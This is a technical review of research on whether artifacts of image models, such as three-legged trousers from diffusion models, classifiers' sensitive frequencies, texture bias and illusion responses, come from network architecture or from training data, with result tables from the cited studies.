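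The formula also shows how patterns begin. Near a uniform grey image, an equivariant network responds to small disturbances like a convolution, so the patterns that grow independently are waves rather than training images. In this example, the longest waves start growing first. Ambrogioni found similar signs of instability in convolutional models trained on clothing images and in larger models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

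### Tests on trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a U-Net, on four datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and CelebA (faces). Each output pixel of the ResNet, which had eight layers, could depend only on a window of 17 by 17 pixels. The U-Net, which also processes the image at reduced resolutions, could in principle use the whole image. Neither network had attention layers, which let each part of an image use information from every other part.

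They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the finished images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The memorizing formula is the ideal score function without constraints.

| Network | Dataset | Local and equivariant | Local only | Memorizing | Local and equivariant, 20 network steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
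| ResNet | FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| ResNet | CelebA | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| U-Net | MNIST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| U-Net | FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| U-Net | CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | CelebA | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The first three columns of results come from networks that removed the noise in 150 steps, and the last from networks that used 20. The formulas always used 20. Kamb and Ganguli quote the ResNet's 150-step results in their abstract but mix the two settings when they discuss the tests, so some figures there differ. The networks match the formulas better with 150 steps, and nobody has explained why.

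The CIFAR-10 results are the most informative because the memorizing formula does badly there. On FashionMNIST, that formula already reaches 0.80 for the U-Net, probably because items of clothing look much alike, so 0.93 is less impressive.

Kamb and Ganguli also tested a ready-made U-Net with attention layers, trained on CIFAR-10. This network violates the assumption of locality, yet the local formula reached a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the memorizing formula. They reused the patch sizes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet rather than fitting the formula to this network. In the most common kind of result, the network seemed to turn part of the formula's mosaic into a recognizable object and smooth the background. Kamb's slides for a 2025 conference talk show an example in which the network generated a dog with three eyes, which line up with features of the formula's output.

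### How padding reveals position

A convolution near the edge of an image needs values from beyond the edge, and most networks supply zeros. This zero padding breaks the symmetry under shifts. Noisy pixels are almost never exactly zero, so a block of zeros in a patch shows the distance and direction of the border.

Kamb and Ganguli adapt the formula by changing its list of candidate patches. A patch that contains no padding can match any interior patch of the training images. A patch at an edge can match only patches at the same distance from that edge, and a patch in a corner can match only patches from the same position. The table's figures for the local and equivariant formula include this correction.

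The patches shrink as generation proceeds, so fewer of them include padding. With the ResNet's largest window of 17 by 17 pixels, 768 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image have padding in their patch. With 3 by 3 patches, only 124 do. Most of the information about position is therefore available early, while the image is still very noisy.

To test the effect of borders, Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets with circular padding, which restores the symmetry by filling in the missing values from the opposite edge. On MNIST, the network's outputs looked less like digits and more like textures, as did those of the formula without the border correction. The training images were the same, so the data alone cannot explain the change. The median r² was 0.77 on MNIST, lower than with zero padding but far above the memorizing formula's 0.15, and 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

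The U-Net trained on faces is the exception in the table, because the formula without equivariance describes it better. The U-Net's window covers the whole image, so it can use the borders to locate every pixel. Position matters in CelebA because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in most pictures. The ResNet's smaller window doesn't reach the borders from the middle of the image, so it can't locate pixels there, and its faces were less well structured than the U-Net's.

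### Trousers with three legs

The networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formula produced the same errors from the same noise. In the last 30% of the process, the patches that best matched the networks were less than about five pixels wide. At that stage, whether pixels become part of a leg doesn't depend on legs further away, so an image can have the wrong number of legs even if each one looks right.

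Small patches don't always cause an error, because earlier steps use larger patches and can determine the number of legs while the image is still blurred. An error arises when those steps don't determine the number, or when a later step turns a faint smudge into another leg.

Before Kamb and Ganguli's work, image models were already well known to produce the wrong number of limbs, so the general explanation came after the fact. But their formula also predicts which starting noise will lead to a third leg in an individual image. They show matching examples but do not report how often the formula gets the number of limbs right. A high r² doesn't show that it usually does, because an extra sleeve may cover only a small part of the image.

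The forecast also depends on a measurement from trained networks. To set the patch size, Kamb and Ganguli ran each trained network on sample noise and compared its estimate at every step with the formula's estimates for a range of patch sizes. They used the size that typically matched best at each step. This size fell from large at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end, and they had no way to predict it. The architecture limits the patch size to 17 pixels for the ResNet and sets no effective limit for the U-Net. These limits don't explain why both networks ended with 3-by-3 patches.

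### Locality from the data

Other networks show the same behaviour. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly each output pixel of a diffusion model responds to each input pixel. At very low noise, each output pixel responded almost only to the input pixel in the same place.

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this locality comes from the training images, not from convolution. The paper starts from the best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy ones. The weights are computed without a neural network and depend only on the noise level and on how pixel values vary together across the dataset.

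Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as neighbours in a photograph might. If the noise also has variance 1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives weight 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbour's. If the noise has variance 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable and the neighbour's adds little. Since the correlation between pixels in natural images mostly falls with distance, the filter is local, and it narrows as the noise disappears.

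For larger images, Lukoianov and colleagues describe the filter in terms of principal components, which are the patterns along which the images in a dataset vary independently. The filter multiplies each pattern by R/(R + 1), where R is the ratio of the pattern's variance to the noise variance. Patterns much stronger than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and much weaker ones are nearly removed.

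Three experiments support their argument. On CIFAR-10, they compared a convolutional U-Net with a diffusion transformer, in which attention connects every part of the image to every other part. The two networks had similar patterns of sensitivity, and both patterns resembled that of the Wiener filter. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, a trained network's sensitivity was not local. It depended on the pixel's position and followed correlations across the face, such as those between the eyes.

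The third experiment changed the data and kept the architecture. Lukoianov and colleagues added a faint letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image, which made distant pixels vary together. They then trained a new U-Net without attention. Its sensitivity took the shape of the W at noise levels where the added signal was strong enough relative to the noise. A convolutional network can therefore learn long-range dependence when distant pixels are correlated in the training data.

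They also used the Wiener filter to improve Kamb and Ganguli's method, replacing each pixel's square patch with the input pixels to which the filter gives enough weight. The table shows the average r² between a trained U-Net and several formulas. For comparison, it also includes a second U-Net that differs from the first only in its random starting weights.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
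|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing formula | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second trained U-Net | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

These values are much lower than Kamb and Ganguli's, but the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different networks and numbers of steps, and one reports averages while the other reports medians. In the table, the new formula does best on all three datasets, although every formula matches the second U-Net poorly on MNIST. A high r² also doesn't guarantee a good image. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which compares several such formulas, describes the Wiener filter's images as over-saturated.

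The new formula also needs some tuning, because someone has to choose the minimum weight at which a pixel counts. Lukoianov and colleagues used a lower threshold for MNIST and FashionMNIST than for the other datasets. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.5% to 5% of the largest weight increased r² from 0.40 to 0.77.

### What the architecture still explains

The experiment with the letter W rules out the strongest version of the architectural account, in which convolution alone keeps a U-Net's patches small, but it doesn't contradict the rest of Kamb and Ganguli's theory. Once the patch size is known, their formula still describes how local patches combine into a new image and why distant parts of that image may be inconsistent.

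Some effects of the architecture don't depend on the origin of locality. No training set can make a single step of the ResNet use information from outside its window. The models with zero and circular padding differed only in architecture, and their outputs differed as the formula predicted. The role of equivariance is harder to judge. Lukoianov and colleagues found that adding shifted copies of the training images did not improve their formula. But in Kamb and Ganguli's tests, equivariance improved the match for the ResNet on all four datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12. For their U-Net, it improved the match by at most 0.03 and worsened it by 0.05 on faces. The difference suggests that equivariance matters most when the network's window is too small to locate each pixel from the borders.

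A direct test of whether locality comes from the data or the architecture would be to rearrange the pixels of every training image in the same random order. This keeps all the correlations between pixels but moves former neighbours far apart. If locality comes from the data, a U-Net's output at each pixel should still be most sensitive to that pixel's former neighbours. If it comes from the architecture, the sensitivity should stay in a compact patch, and the generated images should be poor when their pixels are put back in order. Running the same test on the small-window ResNet and on a transformer would show how much non-local sensitivity each architecture allows.

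Limb errors need a separate test, because similar sensitivity doesn't guarantee similar mistakes. One could train a ResNet, a U-Net and a transformer on the same clothing images, generate a few thousand pairs of trousers from each, and count the legs. The error rates should be similar if the data are the main cause, and highest for the ResNet if the architecture is.

Measured sensitivity also depends on whether the network's output is expressed as an estimate of the clean image or of the noise. Either estimate can be calculated from the other, but the noise estimate contains the noisy pixel itself as an extra term, which makes the response look more local. Lukoianov and colleagues found that the same network's sensitivity looked drastically different under the two conventions, so any comparison of architectures has to use the same one throughout.

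### Transformers early in training

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extend the local theory to U-Nets with attention and to diffusion transformers. On four datasets, the match between the networks' outputs and local formulas peaked at a median r² of roughly 0.9 after about 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. Early in training, networks trained on separate halves of a dataset also produced nearly the same image from the same noise. Local behaviour therefore doesn't require an architecture that imposes it, at least at this stage, which weakens Kamb and Ganguli's original architectural explanation.

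They also derive a critical patch size from the data. If a patch carries more information about its training image than the logarithm of the number of training images, it is enough to identify that image, and the local formula starts to copy it. A smaller patch is consistent with several training images, which the formula can combine. The best patch size is usually close to the critical size, because much smaller patches leave out useful context.

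For grey images whose pixels vary independently, the critical width is

L = √(2 ln N / ln(1 + v/σ²)),

where N is the number of training images, v the variance of a pixel and σ² the variance of the noise. With 50,000 images, the width is about 47 pixels when the noise variance is 100 times v, 5.6 pixels when the two are equal, and 2.2 pixels when the noise variance is a hundredth of v. In real images, neighbouring pixels partly repeat each other and carry less information, so the critical patches are at least this wide. The formula thus reproduces the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

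The width of the Wiener filter shrinks in almost the same way for natural images, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. They differ in how patch size depends on the number of training images, N. The filter depends on the correlations between pixels, which are much the same in 1,000 photographs as in 50,000. The critical size also depends on ln N, and the formula above gives patches 25% wider for the larger set. Measuring the patch size of networks trained on each set would distinguish the two explanations, provided that the networks do work near the critical size.

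### Discrete diffusion

Some diffusion models work with tokens from a fixed list, such as words or a few colours, instead of continuous pixel values. In uniform diffusion, noise replaces some tokens with random ones. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) derives the best local and equivariant predictor for this case. This predictor again compares the noisy patch with every training patch, but measures distance by the number of tokens that differ. Each difference divides a training patch's weight by the same factor, which depends on the noise level. With eight colours and half of the tokens not yet replaced, for example, the factor is nine.

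Bechara and colleagues built networks with a fixed window, so they did not have to measure the patch size after training. For CIFAR-10 images reduced to eight colours, the network and the formula agreed on the most likely colour in 92.2% of cases with 3 by 3 windows, 89.1% with 5 by 5 and 82.5% with 7 by 7. The decline makes sense because larger patches are less likely to have a close match in the training set. Even at 3 by 3, there are 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible patches, but the 5,000 training images contain at most about 5 million. Agreement improved with more training images.

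The theory is less successful for masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of replacing them. Because the visible tokens are always correct, the ideal local predictor uses only training patches that match all of them exactly. If no patch matches, it makes no prediction, whereas a trained network still does. Bechara and colleagues therefore included imperfect matches, with a penalty for each difference that they fitted to the trained network. This brought the formula much closer to the network in nearly all cases, but the penalty, like Kamb and Ganguli's patch size, is known only after training.

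## Image classifiers: texture preference, sensitive frequencies and optical illusions

Image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck", also have artifacts that could come from the architecture or the training images. Researchers have blamed convolution for two of their weaknesses: a faint striped pattern can change a classifier's answer on many different images, and classifiers often rely on an object's texture where people rely on its shape. Some convolutional networks also respond to optical illusions much as people do.

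### Why convolution acts simply on waves

A convolution without an activation function is linear and equivariant to shifts, so when the brightness of a row of pixels follows a sine wave, its output is another sine wave of the same frequency.

A convolution can strengthen, weaken or displace a wave, but it can't change its frequency. To prove this, let v[n] = e^(iωn) be a wave of frequency ω, and let S be a shift by one pixel, so that Sv = e^(−iω)v. A convolution M commutes with shifts, so S(Mv) = M(Sv) = e^(−iω)Mv. Only multiples of v are multiplied by e^(−iω) when shifted, so Mv is a multiple of v and has the same frequency.

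A convolution's kernel determines how much each frequency grows or shrinks. For example, the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) multiplies a wave that repeats every 8 pixels by 0.85 and one that repeats every 4 pixels by 0.5. After ten such layers, the factors are about 0.2 and 0.001. A deep stack of convolutions can therefore respond far more strongly to some frequencies than to others.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, used this property to explain why a single fixed pattern can mislead a classifier on many images. They proved that for a stack of linear convolutions with circular padding, the small input change that most affects the output is a single wave in some mix of colours. If a layer keeps only every s-th pixel in each direction, the most effective change can combine up to s² waves, or four for a stride of 2. Extending the result to real classifiers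 was a hypothesis, because the proof doesn't cover their activation functions.

They tested the hypothesis by adding the same wave to every image and counting how often the classifier's answer changed. For ImageNet, they tested four networks with one wave that worked well on average. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed when each pixel's value could change by at most 10 or 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The optimized patterns come from earlier work that used the weights of trained networks.

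| Added pattern | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave, 10 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Best optimized pattern, 10 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Random noise, 20 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave, 20 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

Two controls support the architectural explanation. Changing one pixel as much as possible almost never changed the answer. On the small CIFAR images, such a change has about the same total size as the wave, so size alone doesn't explain the wave's greater effect. Fully connected networks, which have no built-in shift symmetry, lacked comparable sensitive frequencies on most datasets.

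However, the theory doesn't predict which frequencies will be harmful, so Tsuzuku and Sato had to find them by testing waves on trained networks. On ImageNet, the most harmful frequencies were in the middle of the range. The effect also varies with the training data. On CIFAR-10, the most harmful wave changed between 51% and 82% of answers, depending on the network. On MNIST, it changed 90% of one network's answers but less than 1% for the other three. The architecture thus suggests the shape of a harmful pattern, but the pattern's frequency and strength depend on training.

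### Directions ranked before training

In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found a way to rank patterns without training a network. They began with an artificial task in which every image had the form x = yv + w, where y is the label (1 or −1), v is a fixed wave, and w is random noise containing no v. A classifier only has to measure how much of v is present and check the sign.

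Logistic regression solved this task perfectly for every wave, but several well-known convolutional networks did not, even with 10,000 training images. All except the oldest, LeNet, fitted the training images almost perfectly but did badly on new ones for many choices of v. DenseNet, one of the largest, generalized for only a few frequencies.

The main cause was pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each small block of pixels with its average or maximum. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the pooling layers, the networks did about equally well at all frequencies. Removing pooling also gave the networks more parameters, so the result rules out excess capacity as the explanation.

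Pooling weakens some frequencies more than others. For example, replacing each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average multiplies a wave that repeats every 8 pixels by 0.92, and one that repeats every 8/3 pixels by 0.38. Both waves repeat every 4 pixels in the resulting smaller image, so they can't be separated by later layers. If the slower wave carries the information about the label, that signal keeps 0.92 of its strength and is mixed with noise from the faster wave at 0.38. If the faster wave carries it, the proportions are reversed. Upsampling layers can reverse this merging by copying one frequency to several places in the spectrum.

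Pooling can also weaken some waves more than others without destroying any information. In a simplified linear model, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that a network learns more slowly when the label depends on a wave that pooling weakens.

To rank all directions, not only waves, researchers gave a network random weights many times and each time computed the gradient ∇f, which shows how the output f responds to a small change in each pixel. They then averaged the products ∇f ∇fᵀ into a matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the neural anisotropy directions. An untrained network's output typically varies most along the first and least along the last.

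As the ranking predicted, when the label lay along one of these directions, test accuracy after training fell steadily from the first direction to the last. Frequency alone predicted accuracy less well, because accuracy did not fall steadily as frequency rose. The first directions of a ResNet-18 consisted of several separate frequencies, as expected if strided layers merge them.

Two experiments extended the result to CIFAR-10. In one, the researchers added a faint marker to each training image that indicated its category, then tested a ResNet-18 on images without markers. When the marker lay along the first directions, the network relied on it and classified the test images very badly. When the marker lay along the last directions, the network largely ignored it and performed almost as well as usual.

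In the other experiment, they reversed the order of the directions in every image, so that what had lain along the first direction now lay along the last. This rotates the pixel space and loses no information. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy fell sharply. Good performance on ordinary photographs therefore depends on both the architecture and the data, because the useful features of these photographs tend to lie along directions that the networks learn easily.

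The ranking is a genuine forecast because it can be computed without training or data. It depends on how the random weights are drawn, though, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that their results mostly concern correctly labeled data.

Later work examines how training affects the ranking. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) proposes that training barely changes a network's sensitivity along directions where the untrained architecture has almost none. It reports that networks may fail to generalize when the boundary between categories depends on such a direction. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) looks for preferred directions in diffusion models, and notes that generative models lacked a unified theory.

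### Waves and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, uses the same weights to turn each patch into a token, and passes information between tokens through attention. Its first step is therefore a convolution whose stride equals the width of a patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, Tsuzuku and Sato's result for strided layers allows the most effective pattern to combine up to 256 waves, so we can infer little from it about single waves.

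*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) tested image classifiers by adding waves of different frequencies to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer kept its accuracy at most frequencies, while an ordinary ResNet-50 made many errors at high ones. But BiT, a large convolutional network, was also robust at most frequencies, so convolution alone can't explain the ResNet-50's errors. Both robust networks were first trained on a larger dataset, which the paper gives as one possible reason for their robustness.

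Other tests do find a difference between the architectures. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) found that image changes designed to cause errors were concentrated at high frequencies for a ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the other models. The paper links this to transformers' greater reliance on low frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on the dataset and training method as well as the architecture, and that adding a penalty to the training objective could change them.

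### An elephant-skinned cat

The best-known claim about convolutional classifiers is that they recognize objects by texture. Locality may explain this, since small kernels detect fur or scales more directly than the outline of a whole animal.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks then chose among 16 categories for each image. The shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

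People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer made each photograph look like a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. The same architecture can therefore come to prefer texture or shape, depending on its training data.

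On ordinary ImageNet, a network that could use only small windows of the image, 9 by 9 pixels each, had the right category among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, against 92.9% for a full ResNet-50. On the repainted images, the small-window network scored 10.0% and the ResNet-50 79.0%. Local cues are thus useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet, and if they are nearly enough, training puts little pressure on a network to learn global shape.

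Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the causes of texture bias in ordinary training. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. The clearest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter, because the two tasks then differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution does not prevent them from using shape.

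Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, had the largest effect. The usual method trains on a random crop of each photograph, which often cuts off the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues used larger crops and added colour changes, blur and noise. The table shows the effect on a ResNet-50, with each row keeping the changes above it.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
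|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention lowered the shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%. This attention was restricted to windows of 7 by 7 positions, so each layer still combined only nearby positions, and the experiment doesn't show what unrestricted attention would do.

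Networks that prefer texture can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of such networks. Using activations from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified an image's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time, where guessing would give 6.25%. Shape became harder to identify in the later layers, which suggests these networks discard much of the shape information when classifying an image.

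### Removing one cue at a time

In 2025, a new study rejected the premise that these networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the images and procedure of Geirhos and colleagues:

- The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outlines.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so there is more of it to detect.
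- People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a forced choice doesn't measure how much a classifier depends on a cue. A network may classify by texture when the cues conflict and still need shape to recognize an ordinary photograph. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. They cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. A smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges reduced texture, and converting the image to grey removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, with written category names in place of silhouettes.

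The table shows the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
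| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small pieces of the image were shuffled than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Shuffling leaves the texture within each piece intact, so the drop to 27.6% shows that texture alone is often not enough.

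The comparison between texture and shape is less secure because the two changes weren't equally strong. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between pieces. A fairer comparison would match the strength of the two changes before measuring the drop in accuracy.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call part of that information local shape. Both groups find that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training relies heavily on small-scale structure and relies on the overall arrangement much less than people do.

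The new results agree with Hermann and colleagues on the role of architecture. A modern training recipe raised the ResNet-50's score on the 6 by 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, close to the transformer ViT's 63.6%. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, came closest to people. But the recipes may include augmentations that resemble shuffling, which would make those networks look less dependent on shape than they are. EfficientNet's low score suggests that some designs remain more fragile, though the networks compared also differ in other ways.

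The strongest evidence for the role of the data comes from training one architecture, ResNet-50, on different kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images depended most on texture. A preference built into convolution would not vary with the training images.

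### Illusions in networks that clean up images

In a brightness illusion, two patches of the same grey look different because of what surrounds them. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, tested whether networks make the same errors. They trained three small convolutional networks on photographs, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour of the lighting. They then gave the networks five classic illusions and compared their outputs for the identical patches.

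In the grey versions of four of the five illusions, the denoising network shifted the patches in the direction that people see. The deblurring network did so in four and the colour-correcting network in three. The deblurring and colour-correcting networks both shifted the patches the wrong way in the Dungeon illusion, in which a grey square seems closer to the brightness of its surroundings than it is.

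In a larger denoising network, adding pooling reversed the grey Dungeon illusion. Adding skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers, removed it in most configurations. The researchers found these effects by training and testing each version, rather than predicting them from the architecture.

*Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests to networks with two, four and 17 layers. The smaller networks matched human perception in about 80% of cases. The 17-layer denoiser, which was much better at its task, barely changed the images and showed almost no illusions.

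Even the small networks differed from people in a stricter test. In a standard experiment, people adjust a patch on a neutral background until it matches a patch on a coloured background, which they see as shifted away from the background's colour. When Gomez-Villa and colleagues searched for the neutral-background patch that produced the same response in a network, the smaller networks showed the opposite shift, towards the background's colour. Agreement on the direction of some illusions is therefore weak evidence that networks process images as people do.

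### Natural images as the rival explanation

Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the illusions to the statistics of natural images. Relying on a pixel's surroundings helps with typical photographs but causes errors when the surroundings are misleading. A linear filter reproduced about 95% of the small networks' response, but only 40% of the 17-layer network's. The filter resembled the Wiener filter, which also explains much of the locality in diffusion models.

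A one-dimensional example shows why the architecture doesn't determine the direction of the error. Suppose a grey pixel with value 0.5 lies between either white pixels with value 1 or black pixels with value 0.

| Kernel | Output on white | Output on black | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ½, ¼) | 0.75 | 0.25 | Shift towards the surroundings |
| (−¼, 1½, −¼) | 0.25 | 0.75 | Shift away from the surroundings |

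Both kernels have three weights that add up to 1, so both leave a uniform grey image unchanged. They have the same architecture but produce opposite illusions. The first smooths, as a denoising network must, and the second sharpens, as a deblurring network must. This fits the 2018 finding that only the deblurring network reproduced the grey version of the Chevreul illusion, where uniform bands seem lighter or darker near their edges. However, the denoising network also produced some shifts away from the surroundings, which doesn't fit.

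None of these studies predicted an illusion from the architecture alone, but locality does predict where an illusion can't occur. If a network's window at some pixel lies entirely inside a uniform patch, the output there can't depend on the patch's surroundings, whatever the weights. The denoising network of 2018 had two convolutional layers, so its window was about 9 pixels wide if both used kernels of width 5. Its grey Dungeon illusion disappeared when the squares were 8 pixels wide or more. The colour version persisted at 8 pixels, which is possible because a window of that width still extends slightly beyond the square.

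In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) studied the layers of much larger networks. They compared six diffusion models, including convolutional U-Nets and a transformer, with three networks trained for classification or similar tasks. For 35 colour illusions, they measured how many standard deviations apart each layer's responses were to two regions with the same physical colour. Every diffusion model had a layer where the difference was at least 0.5, while in the other networks it never exceeded 0.5. Ranka and Chopra conclude that training to remove noise matters more than the architecture.

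In one U-Net, the activations also matched a model of human brightness perception. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, reached 0.78 for grey patches on light and dark backgrounds and 0.70 for the Hermann grid, in which people see grey spots where white lines cross. These are the best values among many layers and noise levels, so they probably overstate the typical match.

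Untrained networks provide the most direct test of the architecture's role. Ranka and Chopra varied the strength of two geometric illusions and found that the response of trained U-Nets rose or fell steadily as the strength increased. The responses of untrained U-Nets had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with illusion strength, almost as high as those of trained ones, but whether they rose or fell depended on the random starting weights. The architecture is enough to make activations vary with illusion strength, but training is needed to give the response a consistent direction.

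The internal response also had no visible effect on the images the models produced. Switching off 140 channels (sets of activations that share a kernel) that responded to the illusions reduced the response in a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for random sets of the same size. But when Ranka and Chopra copied activations from an illusion into the processing of a matching image without one, the output pixels did not measurably change. Testing only a model's output, as the early studies did, would miss such a response.

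## Hidden-layer symmetries: activity aligned with neurons and neurons that merge

Shifting or rotating an image changes a network's input. The layers between input and output, called hidden layers, have their own symmetries, which come largely from the activation function. These symmetries help explain two artifacts: activity that lines up with individual neurons, and neurons that become copies of one another.

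The activations of a hidden layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron, so each neuron corresponds to an axis. Researchers often find neurons that respond to one recognizable thing, such as fur or grass. This is puzzling because a network could represent fur by any direction in activation space, and nearly all directions involve many neurons. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) proposes that the symmetries of the activation function predict how activations organize during training. The axes would then matter because common activation functions act differently along them than along other directions, which makes the axes a privileged basis.

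### Two versions of tanh

The usual, elementwise tanh acts on each coordinate separately. Bird compares it with an isotropic version, which shortens the whole vector and keeps its direction:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

Elementwise and isotropic tanh agree along the axes. For example, both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). Off the axes, they differ. Elementwise tanh turns (1, 1) into about (0.76, 0.76), while the isotropic version gives about (0.63, 0.63), because it reduces the vector's length from 1.41 to 0.89 and keeps the two coordinates equal. Elementwise tanh can also change a vector's direction. When it turns (2, 0.5) into (0.96, 0.46), the vector's angle to the first axis grows from 14 to 26 degrees.

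Elementwise tanh is equivariant to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Isotropic tanh is equivariant to every rotation and reflection, so it has no privileged basis.

The isotropic version allows an exact prediction because rotating a hidden layer's incoming weights and reversing the rotation in its outgoing weights is a parameter symmetry. Gradient descent has no preferred axes either, so the original and rotated networks remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. If the starting weights are random and Gaussian, every rotated version of them is equally likely, so over many runs the trained activations can't favour the axes, whatever the data. A single run may still form clusters, but in arbitrary directions.

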